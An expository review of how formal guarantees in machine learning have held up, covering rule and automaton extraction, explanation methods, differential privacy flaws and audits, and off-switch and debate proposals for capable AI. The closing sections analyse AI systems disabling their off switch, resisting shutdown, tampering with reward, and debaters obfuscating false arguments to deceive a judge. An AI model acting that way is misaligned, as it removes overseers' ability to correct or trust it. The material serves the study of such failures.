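Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better way to search for disagreements. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking a teacher questions, and made the network the teacher:

1. L* asks whether the network accepts particular strings, and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
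2. A second program groups the network's states very coarsely and builds another automaton from the groups.
3. Where the two automata disagree about a string, the network settles the matter. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample and proposes a new one. If the grouping is at fault, the program splits one group in two.
4. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

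Every counterexample is real, because the network itself has classified the string. But when the two automata agree at the end, both may still differ from the network in the same way, and Weiss and colleagues state that agreement does not guarantee equivalence. In one of their experiments, the search ended with a two-state automaton that turned out to be a poor match.

The method usually worked well on networks that had learned a simple language. It recovered the right automaton from networks trained on seven standard test languages, taking under two seconds for each. The automata it extracted for somewhat larger languages agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the 1996 method of Omlin and Giles, which divides the range of each number in the state into equal intervals, did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often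 produced over 60,000 states.

More importantly, the search found errors in networks that had apparently learned perfectly. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another had learned to check balanced parentheses from about 44,600 strings without an error, but the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Random sampling did not find such errors in either network.

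By the calculation above, finding no errors in 2,000 tests limits the error rate to about 0.15%. That bound could still be correct, because "25.net" may be very rare among the test strings, which came from a program that generated valid addresses and from altered versions of those addresses.

The parentheses network also shows that an extracted automaton can have a high fidelity score and still fail on deeply nested strings. One automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings but tracked nesting correctly only to a depth of 8. Some training strings were nested as deep as 11, but evidently so few went past 8 that the automaton's errors on them barely lowered its score.

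### Explanations of single answers

By the late 2010s, many researchers had stopped trying to describe a whole model and instead explained one answer at a time. LIME, a method from 2016, makes altered copies of an input, collects the model's answers and fits a simple formula to them. The formula's largest weights show which features seem to matter. SHAP, from 2017, divides the credit for an answer among the features. Both usually query the model on artificial inputs, as TREPAN did.

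*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploited the fact that the made-up records these explainers use often look different from real ones, so a program can learn to tell them apart. The paper built classifiers that used a sensitive attribute such as race on real records and switched to a harmless feature on records that looked artificial. The explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. They could be faithful to the classifier's answers on the inputs the explainer had tried and still be wrong about how it treated every real person.

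Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test records. Doing so would probably have exposed these classifiers, because rules built on the harmless feature would disagree with the classifiers on those records. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a different defence. As with the networks built to mislead verifiers, the attack matters most when the model's supplier has something to hide.

### Checking Anchors rules against every input

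Anchors, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME, explains a model's answer with a rule. If an input meets the rule's conditions, the model should almost always give the same answer. Anchors estimates how often this holds from samples near the input being explained.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checked whether such rules hold for every possible input. The researchers used boosted trees, models that add up scores from many small decision trees, because they could translate these models into logical constraints. A solver then searched for an input that satisfied the rule but for which the model's prediction differed from the rule's.

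One example is a model that classifies animals with one tiny tree per class. The model labels a pit viper a reptile, and the rule Anchors produced to explain this was that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The rule omitted the viper's tail. Because a toad has no tail, the model scores it 0.0079 as an amphibian, which is higher than its score of −0.0445 as a reptile.

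The same constraints can produce an exact explanation. The program starts with all the features of an input and drops them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the model's answer could change without it. For a bear, the only feature left is that it gives milk. Milk gives the class "mammal" a score of 0.3615, and no other class can score above 0.2853 whatever the remaining features are. This proves that the model will classify every milk-giving animal it can represent as a mammal.

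The table shows how often the solver found an exception, and the average number of features in the rules:

| Data | Anchors rules with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Features, Anchors | Features, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
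| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

In these figures, a single exception among all possible combinations of features counts against a rule, even if no real person has that combination. A rule that fails on one input in a million therefore counts the same as one that fails on half of them. Anchors also never claimed that its rules hold everywhere, and LIME ranks features instead of giving rules, so Ignatiev and colleagues had to treat its top features as a rule. The results therefore don't contradict either method's own claim, but they do refute the natural reading of an Anchors rule, which is that anyone who meets the conditions will get the same answer.

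Exact explanations take longer to compute and are harder to read. On the German credit data, they used nine features on average, and repairing an Anchors rule took about 8 seconds. Finding the shortest possible explanation took about a minute. The method also needs a model that can be translated into constraints. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites later versions for random forests and other kinds of model, as well as probabilistic versions that give up some certainty.

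### VIPER, which keeps the tree and drops the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the solution that Kolen had mentioned. Their algorithm, VIPER, extracts a decision tree from a network that controls a machine or plays a game. The tree then replaces the network, so a proof about the tree is a proof about the system people run. The guarantee no longer depends on how closely the tree matches the network.

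VIPER trains the tree in rounds:

1. Let the network act, and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
2. Train a tree on these records, giving more weight to situations where a bad choice costs more. The weight is the difference between the future reward under the network's own choices and the reward after the worst available action.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in the situations that the tree gets into.
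4. Add these records to the rest and train a new tree. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weights matter because fidelity can be a bad guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a task where one policy copies the network in every step except the critical one and earns nothing, while another copies it in only one step and earns almost the full reward. Over 30 steps, the first policy has 97% fidelity and a reward of 0, and the second has 3% fidelity and a reward of more than 29 out of 30.

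"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" applied VIPER to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The extracted decision tree had 31 nodes and got a perfect score in its test games. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault. For both versions, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the player never loses.

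The original network did not lose from that starting position. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose from others, so the proof about the tree gives no assurance about the network the tree was extracted from.

The proof still needs a model of the game, including limits on the ball's speed. The paper also proves that a controller keeps a pole upright, but only for ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the equations of motion. No equations were available for the real Atari version of Pong, so the paper could check only that small changes to a situation leave the tree's action unchanged.

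A program may be able to verify a tree that people cannot understand. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes, and its tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 and earned about 4% less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody can trace the calculations of such deep trees by hand. VIPER thus gave up much of the readability that had motivated rule extraction in the 1990s to get a guarantee.

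### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove claims about a network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

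Studying the weights showed how the models do it. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one, and then copy whatever they attend to most. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of a minimum accuracy over all sequences. The shorter the proof, the more it relies on the explanation:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
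| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also simplify parts of the model, best version | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same with further simplifications | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof works because the model's attention blends the contributions of the numbers in its input. Suppose the model gives the right answer for every sequence that contains 50, ends in 20 and uses only the numbers 50, 12 and 20, and also for every such sequence with 33 in place of 12. Then it must also be right about the sequence 50, 12, 33, 20. The proof therefore needs only a few hundred thousand checks instead of 16.8 million.

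The proof assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which is its main advantage over a fidelity score. A poor explanation can lower the bound but cannot make it false, because the theorem holds for any model of this design. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations of this kind and cites further papers from 2024 and 2025 that use it.

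Assuming the worst case also limits the method to small models. The ones tested had a single layer and roughly 8,300 weights. Even there, when Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices with simpler versions, each replacement caused only a small error, but the worst-case combination of those errors was so large that the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. Interval bound propagation has a similar weakness. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. They suggest that later work might settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would no longer be guarantees in the strict sense.

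## How have privacy guarantees for trained models fared?

A trained model can reveal information about its training examples. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as one patient's file, and uses the model to try to work out whether it was in the training data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of a training method that limits how well any such attack can work. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have used it.

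### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

> Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

In machine learning, the output is the trained model. The number ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵.

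With ε = 1 and δ = 0, anything an attacker sees is at most 2.72 times as likely with Ann's record in the data as without it. The attacker's odds that her record is there can therefore rise by at most the same factor. An attacker who starts 50% sure can become at most 73% sure, and one who starts 1% sure can become at most 2.7% sure. Mironov (2012) points out in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* that this holds whatever else the attacker knows.

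The definition does not cover what an attacker could learn without Ann's record. If a model shows that smokers often get a certain disease, anyone who knows that Ann smokes learns something about her. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one photo and Ann contributed ten, then ε = 1 per photo gives Ann the weaker guarantee of ε = 10.

### The theorems that have stood since 2006

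The Laplace mechanism, the simplest private method, adds random noise to the answer to a numerical question. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the true answer. The probability of the noise falls by a factor of e for every s units from zero, where s is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count, the sensitivity is 1, so ε = 0.5 gives s = 2. Changing one record shifts the true answer, and the noise curve around it, by at most 1. This changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, which proves the privacy guarantee for ε = 0.5.

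Two other results let people build larger methods from this one. Under composition, the total privacy loss from several analyses of the same data is at most the sum of their individual losses. Under post-processing, further computation on a private output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. None of the failures described below refutes any of these three results.

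### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016:

1. Pick a batch at random. Each training example enters it with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
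4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the sum.
5. Adjust the weights with the noisy sum, and start again with a new batch.
6. Calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps.

Clipping ensures that one example, however unusual, can move the sum by at most C, so the designer knows how much noise will hide it. Adjusting the weights is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. The random batches reduce the privacy loss further because a record affects only the rounds that include it, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains.

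### Wrong proofs for the sparse vector technique

The sparse vector technique checks whether each of a long series of counts is above a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and only the "above" answers use up the privacy budget. Researchers published several versions with less noise, and some gave proofs that these were private.

*On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) argued that some variants of the technique were not private for any finite ε. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) found an error in that refutation and analysed six versions of the technique. Two of them, the paper's own and one from a 2014 textbook, were private at the stated ε, while three were not private for any finite ε. The sixth was private only at (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated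 ε, where c is the number of above-threshold answers allowed. In the task it was designed for, c ranged from 50 to 400, so the true ε was about 75 to 600 times the stated one.

One of the versions with no finite ε adds noise to the threshold but not to the counts. Suppose Bob is the only patient, and the algorithm compares the number of asthma patients with the threshold, then the number of diabetes patients. If Bob has diabetes, the counts are 0 and 1, and the answers can be "below, above" when the noisy threshold falls between them. If he has asthma, the counts are 1 and 0, and those answers are impossible because the threshold would have to be both above 1 and no higher than 0. The answers "below, above" therefore reveal that Bob has diabetes.

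Lyu and colleagues think the mistake came from a step that is valid for only one kind of answer at a time. Raising the noisy threshold by 1 offsets one person's effect on all the "below" answers, and lowering it by 1 does the same for the "above" answers, but a proof cannot do both at once. The guarantees failed because their proofs were wrong, and the correct versions need more noise. Lyu and colleagues also think the results of three papers that relied on the faulty versions are invalid.

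### Rounded noise and overflowing sums

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes exact real numbers, and floating-point arithmetic damages this guarantee far more than it damages most of the robustness certificates. If the noise were always even, the published count would reveal whether the true count was odd or even. Mironov showed that rounding has a similar effect in the last binary digits, making some results possible for one dataset but impossible for its neighbour.

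All four publicly available general-purpose systems had this flaw. At ε = 10⁻⁶, an attacker should learn almost nothing from one answer, but could use it to rule out one of two neighbouring datasets nearly 40% of the time. Mironov used the flaw to recover a database of about 18,000 records from a system called PINQ in fewer than 1,000 queries, on a total privacy budget of less than 10⁻⁶. His fix adds the noise and then rounds the answer to a grid about as coarse as the noise. He proved that this barely raises ε under ordinary conditions.

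Mironov also warned that rounding could raise the sensitivity of a sum. In his example, changing one number by 1 changes the computed sum by 129. Ten years later, *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) reported that this part of his paper had gone mostly unnoticed and that essentially all differential privacy libraries underestimated the sensitivity of sums.

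Integers can also cause this problem. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, and in many programs adding 1 to 127 gives −128. One record with the value 1 can then change the sum by 255, but the library adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Real libraries use 32 or 64 bits, where the jump is much larger. If a library underestimates the sensitivity by a factor of 5, a stated ε of 1 is actually 5, and the allowed ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 to 148.

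Both papers describe a gap between the program and the mathematical object in the proof. Many of the repairs were small changes to existing code. Casacuberta and colleagues found the problem while writing proofs for the components of the OpenDP library.

### The shuffling that nobody had analysed

Step 1 of DP-SGD, picking examples independently, produces batches of varying size, which suit modern hardware poorly, and is slow when the data don't fit in memory. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this too, and wrote that they assumed independent picking "for ease of analysis". Many later papers also shuffled the data but reported the ε for independent picking.

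Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for 10,000 steps, one pass through the data and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise σ | ε with independent picking | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

If we ignore δ, an attacker who is 1% sure that a record is present can become 6.7% sure with an ε of 1.96, and 99.8% sure with an ε of 10.994. Without shuffling, the first row's figure would be about 10.997, so in that case shuffling gave almost no protection. One reason is that equal batches leak information about where a record is. An attacker who knows the other records can use the batches that don't contain Ann's to narrow down which batch does.

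The theorem for independent picking still holds, but it did not apply to the programs people ran. The lower bounds for shuffling assume a simplified procedure, specially chosen data and an attacker who sees every noisy sum, so they don't measure how much a typical network leaks. Later that year, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the bounds to several passes and described a practical way to pick examples independently from large datasets.

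### How an audit measures ε

A proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit, by attacking the method and working backwards from the attack's success. The auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, and has the attack guess which are which. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it says "present" when the record is there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it says so when the record is absent. The definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

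> ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the attack outputs "present" for 300 of 1,000 models trained with the record and for 50 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 6, and ln 6 is 1.79. Because these rates are estimated from samples, the auditor uses the lower end of the TPR's confidence interval, about 27.2%, and the upper end of the FPR's, about 6.5%. That gives ε ≥ 1.42 with at least 95% confidence. This result would refute a claim of ε = 1 but not a claim of ε = 2, though a better attack might still refute the latter. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does the same calculation for the "absent" guesses and keeps whichever bound is higher.

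Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used an audit to refute a published privacy claim. A new training method called Backpropagation Clipping had reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a stated ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The auditors used the method to train 100,000 models on MNIST, and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Their attack classified a model as trained with the extra digit if its error on that digit was below a threshold. This was the case for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. Even with extremely cautious confidence limits, these results meant that ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value.

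The program divided the sensitivity by the batch size, 4,096, even though an earlier step had already accounted for it, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which lowers the accuracy considerably. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

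Audits have also confirmed that the shuffling gap affects real networks. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on Fashion MNIST with shuffled batches and a nominal ε of 1. Their audit showed that the true ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 the lower bound was only 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. They acknowledge that the gap often appears only with small batches and fairly strong attackers. Differential privacy has to hold in those cases too, so the claimed ε of 1 was false for batches of 100.

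### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits keep finding errors in the code that implements privacy guarantees. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Its tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and feeds the second run the noisy outputs from the first. Any remaining difference outside the private steps must come from the raw data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

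In IBM's Diffprivlib, for example, a linear regression program calculated one sensitivity from only the lower end of a feature's range, so the sensitivity was zero whenever the lower end was zero. A program by the company MOSTLY AI ran two private steps but counted the privacy loss from only one, so the true ε could be twice the reported one. The audit found no violations in the parts it tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library. This doesn't prove them correct, because the tool checks only the datasets and code paths that someone tries. The count of 13 may be too low, since Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation.

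Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that the standard analysis of DP-SGD covers the noisy sum but not a step that many programs take next, which is to divide the sum by a number that depends on how many examples there are. If every step uses a whole dataset of 100 examples, adding one more makes the program divide by 101, which shrinks the noise on every weight by about 1%. In a model with a million weights, an attacker who knows the other records has a million samples of the noise and can measure its spread to within about 0.07%. The attacker can therefore detect the extra example however much noise the program adds.

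Wang and colleagues audited four implementations, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. They had to use small datasets to keep the audits practical, and one example usually changes the divisor most when the dataset is small. Cebere and colleagues found a related flaw in Opacus and considered it a violation for small datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that recent versions can leak with large datasets too, because they round the expected batch size down to a whole number, and one extra example can increase that number by one. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance would avoid the leak. Defining neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding one would also avoid it, because the size of the dataset is then public.

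Training thousands of models takes too much computation when the networks are large, so some auditors plant many test records in a single training run and count how many the attack identifies. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) discusses evidence that the resulting estimate can be lower than the true ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes audits that need no extra training and compare a finished model's behaviour on records it was and wasn't trained on.

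### InstaHide, a scheme without a theorem

DP-SGD's noise lowers accuracy. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) wrote that a meaningful ε lowered test accuracy by more than 20% even on CIFAR-10, and they proposed hiding the training images instead. Their scheme blends a private image with others, such as one more private image and two public ones, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. The network trains on the resulting images with little loss of accuracy.

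They argued that an attacker would have to solve a difficult computational problem to recover the pictures. This was a conjecture about attackers, with no ε and no limit on what a blend could reveal. They knew that such arguments could mislead, and showed that an attacker can break blends without sign flips by checking the public pictures one at a time, though it may seem necessary to try every combination. They also said the scheme was not meant to be as strong as standard encryption, and released a set of encoded pictures as a challenge.

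Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge within months. It contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the sign flips irrelevant.
2. Train a network to tell whether two encodings contain the same private picture, and use it to sort the encodings into groups.
3. Treat each group as a set of equations with the private picture as the unknown, and solve them approximately.

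The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 pictures, and blending in more pictures made it stronger. Carlini and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an encoding can't both be useful for learning and hide which of two datasets it came from. Huang and colleagues added a footnote to say that their security analysis might need revision.

InstaHide failed at its stated goal of making the pictures hard to recover. Backpropagation Clipping also failed, but its developers could restore the guarantee by adding the noise its theorem required, whereas InstaHide had no theorem from which to work out what to repair.

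### Is a large ε worth anything?

Because a small ε costs accuracy, people often choose a large one. The guarantee then allows a great deal, even if the proof and the program are both correct:

| ε | Most an attacker can rise to from 50% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the theorem allows an attacker to become almost certain that Ann's record was in the data. Critics reasonably call this guarantee nearly meaningless.

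The usual reply is that the bound covers the worst case, in which the attacker knows every other record and may see every step of training, while real attackers know less. Audits partly support this. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) compares ten versions of a defence on CIFAR-10 that have almost the same test accuracy, and reports measured lower bounds on ε from 0 to 1.37. But a lower bound of 0 means only that the audit detected no leakage. Such figures are empirical estimates rather than guarantees, as were the results reported for early defences against adversarial examples.

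Even a large ε protects secrets that are hard to guess. Suppose Ann's record contains a random ten-digit account number. If the model is trained without her record, an attacker has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number. If it is trained with her record, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the chance is at most 2,981 in 10 billion plus δ, or about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from δ. But if the number appears in ten records and the guarantee is per record, the effective ε is 80, and the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

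## What became of guarantees proposed for more capable AI systems?

The guarantees described so far concern systems that researchers could build and test. Researchers have also proposed guarantees for AI systems that may become capable enough to resist correction, or to do work that people can't check. Several of these are theorems about idealised agents, so nobody can refute them by attacking a program, but they fail in practice if a real system doesn't meet their assumptions.

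### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can:

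- disable the switch and act, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0);
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. The person can tell whether the action is good but can't fully describe what they want.

Suppose the robot believes that the action's utility U is +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 0.8, because a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

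The general argument has the same two parts. Compared with acting, waiting makes a difference only when U is negative, and then it replaces a loss with zero. Compared with switching itself off, waiting makes a difference only when U is positive, and then it keeps the benefit. The robot's gain from waiting, over the better of its other two options, is therefore

> gain = the smaller of (average benefit kept) and (average loss avoided)

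In the example, these are 0.8 and 0.4, so the gain is 0.4. The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Earlier work had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

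The result depends on the person choosing well. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 0.4p = 0.8 − 1.2p, which falls below the 0.4 value of acting once p exceeds one third. When the robot is more confident, fewer mistakes are enough to make acting better than waiting. If it is 99% sure that U is +1, acting is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01p, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a completely certain robot, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

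Some researchers think a robot should sometimes act without waiting for human approval. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is very unsure what people want has a strong incentive to wait, but is too inefficient to be useful.

### Wrong models and hidden information

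Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of human values remove its incentive to obey. In a simple case, the programmers overlook the possibility that U, the action's value to the person, is −2, so the robot is certain that U is +1. If it expects the person to err 1% of the time, acting is worth 1 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.99, so it acts. It will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake, even when the action is harmful.

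This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. But an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey therefore argued for systems that obey shutdown commands without needing a complete model of human values. Such systems would rest on weaker assumptions, for example that one small verified module works. Carey also found difficulties with simple ways of building them.

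The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

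| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the person does best to allow it on the new version and refuse it on the old one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version. The best joint plan therefore has the AI bypassing the off switch half the time, although the person is perfectly rational.

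Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. If the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to defer. In between, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the AI defer less. This matters for more capable systems, which are likely to know many things their users don't.

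All these games assume that the AI wants exactly what the person wants, so bypassing the switch helps the person. Someone dealing with a real system can't assume this, and a system with the wrong goals could also claim to know better. The theorems don't show how to build a system that meets the assumption. Garber and colleagues also keep the original game's assumption that asking doesn't lower the payoff, which Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 to be necessary for that game's main results. In the first example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if each question lowers the payoff by more than 0.4.

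The 2016 theorem still holds, but later work has shown that it depends on three conditions: the person is well informed, the model of that person's values is correct, and asking the person questions carries no penalty. Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a new negative result about agents that only maximise expected reward, in a setting where an agent earns nothing after shutdown and earns the most by tampering with the reward.

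### Debate and its complexity theorem

An off switch is less useful if people can't tell whether an AI's work is good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in short statements, with a human judge deciding which system gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that judging a debate would be easier than answering the question.

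"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. A judge with limited time who hears from only one AI can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE probably contains much harder questions than NP.

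A board game shows why debate works. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of 40 moves with ten options at each move. There are 10^40 possible games, far too many to check. In a debate, the AI that answers "yes" plays the first player's moves, its opponent plays the replies, and the judge checks only who won that game. If both AIs play perfectly, the AI that said "yes" wins exactly when the first player can force a win.

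Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that classified MNIST digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These are empirical estimates for one simple task. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether debate works in practice depends on empirical questions about people and the tasks.

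### Obfuscated arguments and the repaired theorems

The guarantee assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which can take a great deal of computation. In the board game, an honest AI might have to search a large part of the 10^40 games to find its next move. Real debaters have limited computing power, and this can favour the dishonest one.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, a 2020 forum post by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes how a dishonest debater can sometimes split a false claim into so many steps that neither side can tell which one is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has to guess which step to challenge, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge will almost always examine a correct step and side with the dishonest debater. The problem doesn't contradict the 2018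 theorem, because a perfect debater would know where the error was.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original debate framework required the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that it covered only systems with no randomness. They designed new rules under which the honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps (a number that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The new rules also cover systems that behave randomly.

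The new theorem applies only to questions that the honest side can settle with a calculation of manageable length. The honest side can then go through the calculation and find the false step. But an AI may have good evidence for an answer without such a calculation, and the obfuscation problem remains in those cases.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published by the same three researchers in 2025, addressed this. An AI called the prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. A second AI, the estimator, gives each a probability, and the prover then has to challenge one of them. The estimator therefore never has to locate the error. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%, so the argument is weak even though every step looks sound.

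The example also shows the limits of this approach. If the right probability for each step is 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the chance for the whole argument falls to 13.5%, and few debaters could tell the two probabilities apart. The 2025 theorem therefore assumes stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. When an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It isn't clear how many important arguments are stable.

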